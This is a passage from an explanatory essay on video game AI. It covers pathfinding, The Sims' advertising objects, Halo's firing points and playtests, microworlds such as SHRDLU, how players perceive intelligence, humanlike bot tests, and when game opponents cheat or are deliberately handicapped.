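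With waypoints, characters follow fixed lines even across an empty floor. A navigation mesh covers the floor with convex polygons instead. A polygon is convex if a straight line between any two points inside it stays inside, so a character can walk directly to any spot in its polygon. A* only has to find the sequence of polygons. Roboticists were using the idea by the mid-1980s, and it became popular in games around 2000.

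The tools for *Halo 2* built such a mesh from the artists' scenery, according to *Dude, where's my Warthog?*, Isla's slides on how the game's characters handled space. The tools also found ledges, corners and walls that a character could lean on. They couldn't find everything, so designers placed hints by hand where characters should jump or climb, and repaired the mesh where the tools had failed.

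The guard still has to walk the route without bumping into things. Games handle this with steering, which uses only his immediate surroundings. In the simple version that ACM Queue describes, the program draws one arrow towards the next waypoint and another away from each nearby obstacle, then adds them up to get a direction and speed. Yet in 2004 developers were spending most of their AI effort on movement, and it was still among players' main complaints. Developers have the greatest advantage when the world stays as they built it, but a game may have to move hundreds of units at once over ground that changes during play. Woodcock adds that developers can't study a map by hand in advance if the game generates it at random.

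### Objects that advertise their uses

*The Sims* applies the same idea to furniture. The player looks after a household of simulated people, called Sims, who have needs such as hunger, energy, hygiene and fun. Forbus and Wright (2001) explain in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* how a Sim finds something to do when the player isn't giving orders. Will Wright designed the game, and Kenneth Forbus is an AI researcher at Northwestern University.

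Every object in the house contains the behaviours it makes possible. Each behaviour has a procedure for carrying it out, a test of whether it is currently possible, and a set of numbers for the needs it will satisfy. Forbus and Wright call these numbers advertisements. A toilet advertises up to 70 for the bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 for fun, depending on how playful the Sim is, so a Sim halfway along the scale gets 6. The developer can also make an advertisement weaken with distance.

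The program compares the behaviours of all the objects, picks the one that would make the Sim happiest, and runs the procedure stored in that object. This is a utility system like the guard's, except that the furniture contains the scores and the actions.

Wright called the technique "smart terrain". Woodcock gives the example of a hungry Sim who walks near a fridge. The fridge advertises food, so he takes some. The food advertises that it needs cooking, and a microwave advertises that it can cook, so he ends up with a hot meal that he seems to have planned, though the program contains no plan.

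One advantage is that a developer can add new objects without changing the Sims. Forbus and Wright demonstrate this by turning a shower into a "Joy Booth", which advertises company, fun and a better mood. The family and the neighbours quickly took to it. In early versions, Sims kept using the booth until they collapsed, and even with the later one they lost sleep and friendships. Forbus and Wright comment that it is fairly easy to make an addictive object and harder to make a collection of objects that Sims will use in a natural-looking way. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog about digital media, describes the trade-off more generally, saying that keeping each behaviour inside its own object makes the game easier to write but the behaviour less coherent.

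According to PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*, early Sims ran their lives better than most players could. The studio, Maxis, therefore had each Sim choose at random from among the best options.

### Firing points and battlefields in *Halo*

An enemy in the shooting game *Halo* (2001) has to decide where to stand during a fight. He could stand almost anywhere, but *The Illusion of Intelligence*, a talk by Butcher and Griesemer, two of the game's developers, explains that the program needs "a discrete answer to a continuous problem". The developers used firing points, a limited set of positions that the program scores and chooses between. The score depends on whether the enemy could see the target from there, how far away the target would be, whether there is cover, and any nearby friends, enemies, vehicles and grenades. To test what is visible, the program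 projects straight lines through the level and checks what they hit.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a point scores 3 for a clear view of the player, 2 for a good distance and 2 for cover. A point beside a rock has all three and scores 7. A point on open ground has no cover and scores 5, and a point behind a wall has no view and scores 4. The first alien goes to the rock. A point loses 4 if another alien is already there, so the rock is worth only 3 to a second alien, who goes to the open ground instead. The player then throws a grenade at the rock, which takes 10 off its score. For the first alien the rock is now worth −3, the open ground 1 and the wall 4, so he runs behind the wall. The aliens have spread out and one has taken shelter, using only these sums.

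In *Halo 2*, designers placed the positions by hand and grouped them into areas. Isla calls an area a "playground" because the characters could act freely within it. Designers controlled the battle by moving the characters from one area to another.

The first *Halo* worked in a similar way. Each group of enemies had a large territory to occupy and a condition for retreating, such as a certain number of deaths or the player reaching a certain place. When it was met, the survivors fell back to a smaller position that was easier to defend. About 80 per cent of the encounters needed nothing more complicated. To the player it looked like an army losing ground and regrouping, but the designer had chosen both positions in advance.

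The shape of the levels mattered just as much. An enemy in a corridor has little chance to do anything clever, so Butcher and Griesemer recommend connected spaces, where enemies can attack the player's flank. The player can also flank them and watch how they react. Because fights in such spaces tend to become chaotic, the designers added what they called a killing zone, an open area between two positions with good cover. Several enemies could then fight at once while the battle kept a clear direction.

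The developers also adjusted the distance at which players fought. Enemies seemed oblivious to danger when a player shot them from far away, and looked robotic and awkward at arm's length. Bungie, the studio, used playtests to adjust the range of the weapons and the distance at which enemies became active, instead of writing better behaviour for both situations. This kept most fights at the range where the AI worked best. A robotics team can't normally change the environment to suit its machine in this way.

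Designers also simplified what the characters knew. A character in *Halo 2* kept track only of possible targets, players, vehicles and dead bodies. Isla points out that even "behind" is complicated, because the program could in principle record how every object stands in relation to every other. *Halo 2* did not record all these relations. When a character lost sight of a target, the program checked whether something breakable was in the way, and if so the character might smash it. Other objects had markers for vaulting or for peering round a corner, each with an arrow showing the side from which it applied.

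### The blocks world and other microworlds

Academic researchers had simplified their worlds in much the same way thirty years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, an account of work at the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Minsky and Papert (1972) call such a world a "micro-world". They describe it as a fairyland so simplified that almost any statement about it would be false of the real world.

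The best-known example is the blocks world of SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that answered questions and obeyed commands in typed English. The conversation was about toy blocks and pyramids on a table, which could be moved by a robot arm that existed only as a picture on a screen. SHRDLU didn't have to recognise a pyramid, because its data included the entry "(IS :B5 PYRAMID)", just as the data in *The Sims* identified a door. Blocks could not rotate. The program treated an object as supported only by whatever was directly below its centre of gravity, so it could not recognise that a block bridging a gap between two others had any support.

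The difference is that Minsky and Papert planned to spend much of the laboratory's effort on a collection of microworlds and eventually learn how to "knit them together". They compare this to how an engineer studies a machine. The engineer first assumes that its parts are perfectly rigid and frictionless, and calculates that it would offer infinite resistance at one frequency. This is absurd, but an experienced engineer recognises it as a sign that the real machine resonates near that frequency, and switches to a slightly more realistic model to study the resonance. A simple model is useful in this way only to someone who knows where it fails and what to replace it with, and the researchers still had to put that knowledge into a program.

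The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1998), a long-standing critic of AI, recalled in a lecture at the University of Houston that people had hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds, until problems appeared. He cited the difficulties of Eugene Charniak, whose work on children's stories Minsky and Papert had held up as a promising start. The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further and argued that simulations could not teach an AI to reason about the real world, according to *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Michael Wooldridge's history of AI.

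Researchers eventually got past the blocks world by training general language models, not by joining microworlds together. Affine Layer, a programming website, gave the requests from Winograd's original dialogue to several models. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro (2025) scored 38 out of 41. One version of SHRDLU scored 40 and another, apparently faulty, scored 13. The scoring was rough and each program ran only once, but a general model nearly matched a program built for toy blocks. GPT-5 Pro's run cost about $95 and took almost five and a half hours, whereas SHRDLU's cost practically nothing. Labels are therefore still very good value for a developer who already knows which objects are in the game.

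Most game developers did not want to leave their small worlds. The speakers' notes to *The Illusion of Intelligence* warn anyone hoping to make truly intelligent enemies that "we don't know how to do that, but it sounds really hard". Wright had a similar attitude. In an interview, Pearce (2002), *Sims, BattleBots, Cellular Automata God and Go*, he fondly remembers an early flight simulator as a "little micro-world" that was self-consistent but only roughly like reality. When a computer could not simulate some part of a character, he left that part to the player's imagination.

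Developers had one reason to want less simplification, which was the work of labelling. Designers had to mark the useful places in a room by hand and had no time to record how they were related, so Isla would have liked the program to work out which part was "behind the desk" or "by the couch". After *Halo 2*, he still listed rooms and doorways among the unsolved problems. But he wanted automatic labelling to save designers' time and improve characters' behaviour in the next game, and neither purpose required a character that could cope outside a game.

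### Does it count as intelligence if the furniture knows how to cook?

A Sim makes dinner by following instructions stored in the fridge, the food and the microwave. One could therefore argue that the Sim shows no intelligence and that any competence belongs to the designers who wrote the instructions.

This argument would rule out human intelligence too, because people also rely on knowledge outside themselves. They follow recipes and road signs, and they push a door when they see a flat plate on it. Minsky and Papert wrote that people pick up much of what they can do from their culture, and that the secrets of how knowledge is organised "lie largely outside the individual". Ants also rely on their surroundings, finding food by following chemical trails that other ants have laid. Wright based the Sims on the ants in his earlier game *SimAnt*, which chose their activities by such trails.

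A commenter on *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an online discussion, defends SHRDLU similarly. The commenter argues that understanding is having an accurate model of one's world, which SHRDLU had, and that its fault was that nobody could extend the model to anything more complex. This seems about right for the Sims too, but it leaves out an important difference between a Sim and a cook, which shows up when the surroundings are misleading or give no cues. Someone who follows a bad recipe will probably not use it again, and someone with no chair can sit on a crate that nobody has labelled as a seat. Ants add to the trails they follow, whereas a Sim only reads advertisements and can't tell afterwards whether an object was as good as advertised.

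Forbus and Wright suggest a remedy as an exercise for students who want to program new objects. The program would record a Sim's needs before and after the Sim used an object, compare the change with what the object had advertised, and give that object's advertisements more or less weight in future. This would let a Sim learn something about an object that the object's designer had not written down.

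## Apparent intelligence: why simple characters can seem clever

Apparent intelligence is how clever a character seems to the person playing or watching. A Sim who makes himself dinner, for example, looks as if he planned the meal. Believability is how alive or human the character seems, and competence is how well it does its task, whether or not anyone sees. A warehouse guard who grumbles about the cold is more believable than a silent one, but he is no better at guarding. A guard who reacts in a fortieth of a second and never misses is extremely competent, but players will soon take him for a machine.

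A studio gains little from a character's competence if players don't notice it. A guard may plan a brilliant ambush that the player never sees because they take a different corridor. Studios often do better with a simple rule that makes players imagine an ambush, and players imagine such things very readily.

### ELIZA and the intentional stance

ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, describes its method as simple pattern matching. If someone mentioned their mother, for example, a rule could detect the word "mother" and trigger a request to hear more about the family. The program had no information about mothers, but it rarely needed any, because therapists often answer a remark with a question. Dill uses ELIZA to show that people easily believe in a simple program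 but quickly stop when it misbehaves.

Weizenbaum had already seen people react this way to a game. According to Wikipedia's *Illusion of understanding*, he wrote a program in 1961 that could beat people at five-in-a-row, a simple board game. The losers' reactions led him to conclude that people who write such programs mean to deceive at least part of their audience, if only for a while. Researchers now use the term "Eliza effect" for the habit of reading more intelligence into a system than it has.

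In an influential account, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people in such cases take what he called the intentional stance. They treat the machine as a rational agent, ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly. They could in principle predict its behaviour from its physics or its design, but for a complicated machine this is hopeless. Someone playing a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict fairly well that it will move its queen out of danger.

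People can take this stance towards a machine that has nothing like a mind. In *Trigens Can't Swim*, Pinchbeck (2008) applies the idea to shooting games. In *Doom* (1993), if a zombie accidentally shoots an imp, the imp throws a fireball back. The rule is very simple, but players see an angry imp taking revenge. They can use this interpretation to win, by luring one monster into another's line of fire and letting them fight. Pinchbeck also sketches a rule that makes a wounded character move faster and shoot more often but less accurately. Most players would see rage or panic, although the rule only changes a few numbers.

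Players also bring knowledge from outside the game. The Trigens of *Far Cry* (2004) are genetically engineered apes that drown in fairly shallow water and normally stay out of it. Few players have seen a gorilla swim, so they conclude that Trigens are afraid of water. The game's human mercenaries can swim and raise the alarm, which Trigens can't. But once in the water they tend to stay there, unable to use their guns, shouting abuse while the player picks them off. Pinchbeck calls this a "pool party". The mercenaries have more abilities than the apes but look much more stupid in the water, because players know how people behave when someone is shooting at them.

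This gives developers a reason to avoid human characters. *7 Ways to Make Your AI Smarter* (Hale, 2009) argues that the grunts in *Halo* would have seemed less clever if they had looked human. The demons and zombies of *Doom 3* (2004) rarely use their surroundings, and players accept this because they don't expect zombies to be clever.

Players may even see intelligence where there is no AI. Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns, researchers at the University of York, told players that the survival game *Don't Starve* had an "adaptive AI" that fitted the map to their skill. The game had no such AI, but the 21 players found it more immersive when they believed it did, according to Vice. The Escapist quotes one player who thought the AI had "put me in a safer environment" and supplied resources as needed. The Escapist also reports that the round with the supposed AI came second, so practice may explain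 some of the extra enjoyment, though not why players described the decisions of a system that didn't exist.

### The *Halo* playtests

Bungie asked players directly how intelligent its enemies seemed while it was developing *Halo*. For each playtest, the studio brought in 25 to 35 people who were not devoted gamers and had never played *Halo*. They played for an hour and then filled in a questionnaire. The designers had to watch, and at one early session more than half the players asked if they could stop and go home. These details come from the speakers' notes to Butcher and Griesemer's 2002 talk, which are online as *They're Random, Baby!*

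In the talk itself, Butcher and Griesemer compared the answers from a test with weak enemies and a test with tough ones:

| Players' answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

Butcher and Griesemer present these figures under the heading "Lifespan", so the main change was presumably how much damage an enemy could take before it died. They don't list the settings, so the tough enemies may also have hit harder, but they give no sign that those enemies made decisions differently. This fits the accounts of the finished game in PopMatters and Hale. Both say that the main difference between *Halo*'s enemies on the easiest and hardest settings is their health, though Hale adds that on the hardest setting they also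 aim better and do more damage.

Tougher enemies may have seemed more intelligent for two reasons. An enemy who survives longer has time to dive for cover, retreat and throw a grenade, so the player sees more of the behavior the developers wrote. Players may also judge intelligence by difficulty, and the speakers warn in their notes that people assume easy enemies are stupid. The playtests can't separate these explanations because Bungie didn't include a third group of enemies that were equally tough but could only stand still and shoot. If players had called those enemies very intelligent too, it would have shown that toughness alone was enough to make enemies seem intelligent.

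The groups were also small. All the percentages for the weak enemies are multiples of four, which is what 25 questionnaires would produce. If so, the 8 per cent who called the weak enemies very intelligent were two people, and the 20 per cent who called them unintelligent were five. In the other test, 43 per cent would be between 11 and 15 people. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in groups of this size. But the two groups consisted of different people, who may have played different versions of the game, and Bungie wanted to improve a product rather than run a controlled experiment. The result is good evidence that apparent intelligence can change a lot without any change in how characters decide, though it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in another game.

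Players also misread behaviour that the designers had put in deliberately. In early versions of *Halo*, enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising a threat, as a surprised person would. This let players shoot first or back away. Players took the pause for a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (Wu, 2007) points out that the pause later returned for the Jackal snipers of *Halo 3*, who had been among the most frustrating enemies in *Halo 2* and became far more enjoyable. Hesitation probably looks stupid in an enemy across the room, but players badly need the extra time against a distant sniper.

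The team's biggest surprise was how much players missed. Grunts ran away when the elite leading them died, but at first nobody noticed. The developers kept adding clues until every grunt fled every time, screaming and waving its hands above its head, and about half the time one of them shouted "Leader Dead, Run Away!" Even then, the speakers guessed that fewer than a third of players connected the panic with the leader's death.

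Bungie concluded that players had to be able to see a character's reasons. *They're Random, Baby!* calls the smartest AI in the world useless if players can't tell what it is thinking. The team dropped hidden moods and random choices, and gave each decision its own animation and speech. It gave each species a simple personality, so that players who had seen one cowardly grunt could predict the next. Players supplied the larger purposes. For example, they assumed that enemies standing near a power switch knew they were meant to protect it. Bungie tried not to spoil the impression, and the speakers admit in the same notes that they "mostly faked this."

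A character can also be more sophisticated than it looks. In *AI-Based Game Design*, Eladhari, Sullivan and colleagues discuss the "Tale-Spin effect", named after an early story-writing program whose complex workings were hidden from its readers. Their own example is *Prom Week*, a game about teenagers in the days before a school dance, in which the program reasons about who likes whom and why. At first, players couldn't see why the characters acted as they did. The developers then displayed so much detail that players lost track of the story. They finally succeeded with a summary in the terms players already used, such as whether Zack wants to date Lil.

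### Barks

A bark is a short spoken line that tells the player what a character is doing or thinking, such as "Grenade!" or "I'm hit!" Characters don't need barks to coordinate with each other, because the program can pass messages between them silently. *Halo* had 5,147 recorded lines for 12 speaking characters. Hundreds of events a second could prompt a line, and the program filtered them by priority and relevance before it chose one.

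The soldiers of *F.E.A.R.* show how much barks can add. The planner chose each soldier's own actions, while a separate, simpler part of the program grouped nearby soldiers into squads and gave them orders. According to Orkin, there were only four squad behaviours: getting into cover, advancing to closer cover, moving in single file, and searching in pairs. Flanking was not among them, but a soldier could appear to flank the player when he was only looking for cover. If the player's shots made his hiding place unsafe, and the only other cover he knew about was on the far side of a wall, he would go round the wall and come out beside the player.

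The soldiers' spoken lines, called barks, made their coordination seem deliberate. The program decided what the squad would do, then chose lines for the soldiers to say about it. Orkin preferred conversations to announcements, so when a soldier was hurt, another would ask for his status and he would answer. If a soldier came under fire and the program couldn't find him a better position, he shouted "I've got nowhere to go!", which explained why he stayed put when he would otherwise have looked too stupid to move.

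Sometimes a soldier's spoken line had no action behind it. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements, but the game had no way to send any. The player went further into the level, met more soldiers who would have been there anyway, and assumed that they had answered the call. One player wrote admiringly on a forum that the soldiers "actually DO what they're told", but the program had chosen their actions before it chose the orders.

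Orkin's later chapter, *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, sums up the team's approach as "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." Orkin reports that developers remember the game for its planner, but that its reviews and forums show players were most struck by the squads. This suggests that what players admired most owed a great deal to well-timed speech, although it is not a controlled comparison with a silent version of the game. Hale gives a similar example from *Half-Life* (1998), where a soldier who ran out of cover for no reason would look like a fool, but the same suicidal run looked like a tactic if somebody first shouted "Flank Left!"

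Barks can also go wrong. The team inserted the lines by hand in many parts of the code and needed a lot of trial and error to get soldiers to say the right things at the right times. Orkin gives the example of a soldier asking for the status of a colleague whose limbs have just been blown off by an explosion.

### Complex opponents that players don't appreciate

If simple characters can seem clever, a studio may wonder what it gains from more sophisticated ones. Wetzel and Anderson had people play a turn-based strategy game against two dozen different computer opponents for *What You See Is Not What You Get* (2017), a chapter in the handbook *Game AI Pro 3*. The players ranked the opponents by difficulty, realism and fun, and described the strategy they thought each one was following.

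The more complex programs often scored higher in the game, but players didn't find them harder, more realistic or more fun than much simpler ones. The opponent that players considered most realistic used a Monte Carlo method, which typically plays out many random continuations and chooses the move that did best on average. Wetzel and Anderson thought it was arguably the least humanlike program in the test. People don't choose moves by imagining thousands of random games, but players saw only the program's moves, not how it chose them.

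Unlike in the *Halo* result, the stronger opponents here didn't seem more impressive, probably because players didn't notice the extra strength. In a shooting game, an enemy who survives a whole magazine of bullets is obviously tough, whereas in a strategy game a slightly better opponent gains a little on each of many turns. Wetzel and Anderson also found that nothing they measured correlated strongly with how much people enjoyed an opponent, so a studio can't assume that realism or difficulty will make a game more fun.

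### Measuring how human a bot seems

Some researchers have tried to measure humanlikeness more systematically. *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels* (Laird and Duchi, 2001) tested a bot that played the shooting game *Quake II*. The bot used 715 rules in Soar, a general system for reasoning with rules. It saw only what was in front of it and heard only nearby sounds. Laird and Duchi made 11 versions, changing one setting at a time: decision speed, aiming skill, number of tactics, or aggressiveness.

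Each version played the same human expert for three minutes, as did five human volunteers, who ranged from novices to experienced players. Laird and Duchi recorded every match from the player's point of view. Eight judges rated the recordings, three judges to each, scoring the player's skill and humanness from 1 to 10 and saying whether they thought it was a person or a program. Laird and Duchi had the judges watch rather than play because someone in a fight can't pay full attention and sees only part of what an opponent does.

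The table shows the results for the two settings that mattered most. The kill ratio is the number of times the bot killed the expert divided by the number of times the expert killed the bot.

| Version of the bot | Kill ratio | Skill rating | Humanness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every 0.5 seconds | 0.00 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Decides every 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Decides every 0.1 seconds | 0.63 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
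| Decides every 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Decides as fast as possible (about 0.025 seconds) | 0.93 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Poor aim | 0.00 | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Good aim | 0.56 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Best aim | 0.93 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

The bot was most competent at the fastest of its five decision speeds, but the judges rated it as more skilled and more human when it made ten decisions a second, which is close to Laird and Duchi's estimate of human decision time. Better aim made the bot more successful and more impressive, but the best aim was beyond human ability and made it seem less human. The version with poor aim never killed the expert, but no other version seemed more human. Adding tactics made almost no difference to the kill ratio, but the humanness rating rose from 3.25 to 5.

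The judges correctly identified the human players in 16 of 18 votes, but they also mistook bots for humans in 21 of 48. Every judge who saw the bot that made a decision every tenth of a second voted it human. The judge who knew the game best, and who was the only one to identify every player correctly, did not see that bot. Even the lowest-rated human volunteer scored 6.83 for humanness, just above the best bots.

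Laird and Duchi call this a pilot study, and the ratings vary a lot. The version with the highest settings seems to appear in every comparison, and its skill rating was 6.0 in one, 8.0 in another and 4.25 in the one for tactics. The broad finding is still believable because they give a specific explanation, which is that people have limits and a bot without those limits is recognizable as a bot. For example, they noticed that their bot turned much faster than any of the volunteers.

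Hingston's BotPrize, which he first held in December 2008, put the judges into the game. A judge, a human player and a bot fought a three-way match in *Unreal Tournament 2004*, another shooting game. The judge tried to work out which opponent was human, while the human player simply tried to win. The judge and the human player saw the arena on screen, while the bot received data about what its character could see and hear. A games company, 2K Australia, offered 7,000 Australian dollars for a bot that passed, or 2,000 for the most humanlike one if none did. No bot passed in the first year.

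Two bots passed in 2012. By then, players gave their verdicts during the match by tagging each other with a special gun. Judges took each winning bot for human about 52 per cent of the time, while the human players averaged about 40 per cent. One winner, UT^2, came from Risto Miikkulainen's group at the University of Texas. It fought with neural networks that the group had evolved under limits on accuracy, and if it got stuck, it replayed movements from recordings of people. The other, Mihai Polceanu's MirrorBot, looked for opponents who weren't attacking it and copied their movements after a short delay.

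These two bots must have fitted the judges' idea of a human better than the humans did, since a bot can't be more human than a person. If a judge stops shooting and jumps up and down to see what happens, an opponent that jumps back, as MirrorBot would, seems friendly and alert, while a human player who is trying to win may just shoot the judge.

Expectations influence players of strategy games too. Van Ham found in *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* that trained agents could reproduce human styles of play without human examples, but players judged humanlikeness more by whether an opponent seemed intelligent and fair. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) asked people about levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and the puzzle game *Sokoban*, some designed by humans and some by programs. Players couldn't reliably tell which were which, but they rated the levels they believed to be human work as more fun and better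 looking. The belief may have raised the ratings, or players may have concluded that a person made the levels they enjoyed.

### Judging a machine by its behaviour

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a computer could pass for a person in typed conversation, it would in some sense be thinking. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, discuss the common objection that the test mainly measures deceptive mimicry. Game developers' experience supports this objection, at least for short tests with busy or inexperienced judges. Hingston accepts the objection for his own contest. He regards intelligence as only one possible way to appear human, and would not call a bot intelligent just because it had passed.

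Soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* seem intelligent only under favourable conditions. Fights are short, players are busy trying to survive, and they want their enemies to be worth beating. A player who hid after a soldier called for reinforcements and waited would find that nobody came. The soldiers are therefore a weak example for anyone who might argue that intelligence is nothing more than an appearance because people judge each other by behaviour too. Eladhari and colleagues argue that this kind of fakery can't support new sorts of games, because players who are encouraged to experiment with characters are more likely to find the gaps.

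A judge therefore learns more by choosing new situations than by watching a performance someone else arranged. Tasks with a clear outcome also help, because a program that appears to have checkmated a champion has done so. A poor impression is also weak evidence of what a program can do, as early versions of *Prom Week* showed.

Dennett's idea of the intentional stance helps separate the real abilities from the fake ones. In a 1969 passage that Pinchbeck quotes, Dennett held that a computer has beliefs and goals only relative to how people interpret what it does. Later he put more weight on whether the interpretation keeps giving correct predictions. If a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* were really calling for reinforcements, his call should bring more soldiers, but it doesn't. If he is trying to reach the player and has registered that the door is blocked, he should look for another way in, and he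 does. He would probably do the same in a room that Orkin had never seen.

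## Cheating and handicaps: what makes an opponent fair and enjoyable

A game's AI cheats when it uses something that the rules, as the player understands them, deny it. This can be extra information, such as the position of a hidden army, extra resources, such as free gold, or exemption from a rule, as when a unit jumps across the map instead of walking. The soldier in *F.E.A.R.* who calls for reinforcements misleads the player but gains nothing, because none come, whereas some other games do create the reinforcements from nothing.

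What counts as cheating depends on what the player understands, because few games spell out the rules for the computer's side. Nobody expects an alien in *Halo* to have the same health as the hero, so unequal health there isn't cheating. In a game like *Civilization*, where the computer runs an empire as the player does, people expect equal treatment. Soren Johnson, a designer and programmer on that series, calls such games symmetrical in Designer Notes' *GD Column 7* (2009). Even in an asymmetrical game like *Half-Life*, he says, players would be furious if enemies warped around the map to get behind them.

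### Dill's hard cases

Dill doubts that developers agree on what counts as cheating, and lists some unclear cases. A character may be slightly more powerful than the player, or carry an item that justifies the extra power. In a strategy game, the computer may pay less for its units, and the player may set the size of that discount by choosing a difficulty level.

An opponent's extra power is a cheat only if the game has led the player to expect an even match. If the power comes from an item, it is legitimate when the player could get the same item. Otherwise the item is an excuse, though players often accept a visible excuse more readily than a hidden bonus. Cheaper units amount to extra resources, so a secret discount is a cheat in a symmetrical game. If the player chose to give the opponent that discount, the code may be identical, but the discount is a handicap, like a chess master's agreement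 to start without a queen.

Some developers tell players which difficulty levels give the computer an advantage. *Fairness in computer AI*, a developer's forum post about a strategy game, lists eight levels from "Fool" to "Incredible". At the sixth, "Intelligent", the computer uses its best methods with no bonuses or penalties, and at the two levels above that it gets bonuses.

A player can still agree to a difficulty level without knowing what it includes. In Matchstick Eyes' *When losing in games is NOT fun*, a blogger discovers late in a one-on-one strategy game that the computer is close to a diplomatic victory. It had an "AI Relationship Bonus" of 10, presumably because of the high difficulty setting. The blogger admits they should have switched off diplomatic victories, but still felt robbed.

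Speed is harder to classify as fair or unfair. Professional *StarCraft II* players perform around 300 actions a minute, and *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) notes that people accuse faster programs of playing unfairly. The game has no rule against fast play, but human players assume their opponents are limited by the speed of human hands. If cheating includes violating that assumption, a program can cheat while following the game's rules.

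### *Warcraft*, *Kohan 2* and *Warcraft II*

The original *Warcraft* gave the computer opponent free resources and exempted it from the rules. The game kept creating attackers until the player's defence nearly broke. If a beginner's base can survive 12 attackers and an expert's can survive 40, the beginner faces about 12 and the expert about 40, so good preparation goes unrewarded. Dill thinks the internet has made players much harder to fool with such tricks than they were in 1994.

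*Kohan 2* (2004), a strategy game that Dill worked on, cheated much less. Both of its cheats involved information, and the first helped the computer explore. About every 30 seconds, the computer had a chance of sending its scouts to an area that contained something good. This prevented the occasional game in which it missed every nearby resource and never became a threat. Dill doesn't give the odds, but if they were one in ten, the computer would get this help every five minutes on average, and would go without it for the first ten minutes in only 12 per cent of games.

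The second cheat gave the computer a running estimate of the enemy's strength in each area, but not the positions of individual units. The computer could then send an attack or defence of sensible size, and didn't waste armies on futile expeditions. Reviewers noticed neither cheat, and many of the intelligent behaviours they praised were side effects of the cheating.

Dill let the computer cheat because guessing is hard for a program. A person who sees an army vanish into the fog remembers it, guesses where it went, and can often tell whether the next army is the same one. Players also judge the computer's bad luck more harshly than their own. When they can't find any resources, they blame luck and start again, but when the computer can't find any, they win easily and conclude that it is stupid.

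The workers in *Warcraft II* (1995), called peons, often got stuck in traffic jams. *1997 CGDC AI Roundtable Moderator's Report* (Woodcock, 1998) describes how developers discussed the problem at a conference in April 1997. If the player was looking at the jam, they could sort it out themselves. If the player was looking elsewhere, the developers suggested, the program could teleport some of the peons to their destinations.

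This exemption from the rules would help the player, who would otherwise finish a battle with no money for reinforcements. Nearly every developer in the room had written an AI that cheated, mostly to make the game more enjoyable for players. They all still preferred programs that followed the rules where possible.

### Which cheats players resent

Johnson could compare how players reacted to the several advantages that *Civilization* gave its computer opponents. On higher difficulty levels, the computer got discounts on units, buildings and technologies. Players rarely objected, because the effect on any one turn was too small to notice, and those who looked into the details usually understood the reason for the discounts. But they objected when the first *Civilization* created free units in unexplored territory, or suddenly gave a computer opponent a complete Wonder, a special building that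 only one side can own.

Suppose a Wonder takes 300 units of production and both sides produce 10 a turn. With a 10 per cent discount, the computer finishes in 27 turns and the player in 30. The player loses a close race and may wish they had started sooner. If the game instead gives the computer the Wonder on turn 29, the player loses 29 turns of work to something no human opponent could have done. The discount may well win the computer more Wonders over a whole game, but players can accept it.

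Players also complained about behaviour that wasn't cheating. In the first *Civilization*, the computer's empires always declared war on a player who was leading in 1900 AD. Most people would readily gang up on a human leader, but they thought it unfair when the computer did it. For *Civilization III*, the developers made diplomacy ignore whether an opponent was human. Players then noticed that the computer's empires traded technologies freely and had all reached about the same level, and suspected them of colluding. Designer Notes reports that the team deliberately restricted this trade in *Civilization IV*.

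*Puzzle Quest*, a game about lining up coloured pieces, didn't cheat. New pieces fall in from above, and about 2 per cent of the time three of the same colour arrive together and score again. Over 50 such drops, the chance of this happening at least once is about 64 per cent. When these lucky drops helped the computer, many players were convinced the game was rigged, and the developers' denials didn't persuade them. Johnson advised rigging it in the player's favour, so that only the human got lucky drops, and giving the computer visibly stronger equipment to compensate.

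Players can also suspect cheating when opponents play skilfully. Kotaku Australia retells an anonymous developer's story about testing a shooting game in which one enemy kept the player busy while others crept round the side. Players hated it, often because they hadn't seen the others move. A player can't tell an enemy who walked behind them unseen from one the game has just put there.

### Weakness on purpose

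In a shooting game, cheating is seldom necessary because a program can easily aim perfectly, so developers have to weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, a university lecture by Laird and Jamin, gives eleven rules for this from the game programmer Lars Lidén. The first is not to cheat, and most of the others hold the enemies back. Enemies should miss with their first shot, give a warning before attacking from behind, and attack only a couple at a time while the rest look busy. They should also ease off when the player is nearly dead.

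Lidén also recommends giving enemies terrible aim, because it fills the air with bullets without killing the player. Soldiers in *Half-Life* could fire across a spread of up to 40 degrees. A player half a metre wide and ten metres away fills about 3 of those degrees, so if the shots spread evenly from side to side, at most one in fourteen would hit. At three metres, about one in four would hit, which makes close fights more dangerous without any extra rule.

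Some games decide whether a shot will hit before aiming it. *AI in First-Person Shooter*, a set of lecture slides, describes a program that calculates the chance of a hit from the enemy's skill, the distance, the player's movement and the available cover, then draws a random number to decide the result. If the shot is to miss, the program aims outside the player's body but within view, so that the player sees the bullet go past and feels in danger. In *BioShock*, according to Kotaku Australia, an enemy's first bullets always missed, and the huge armoured Big Daddies moved more slowly when the player was facing away.

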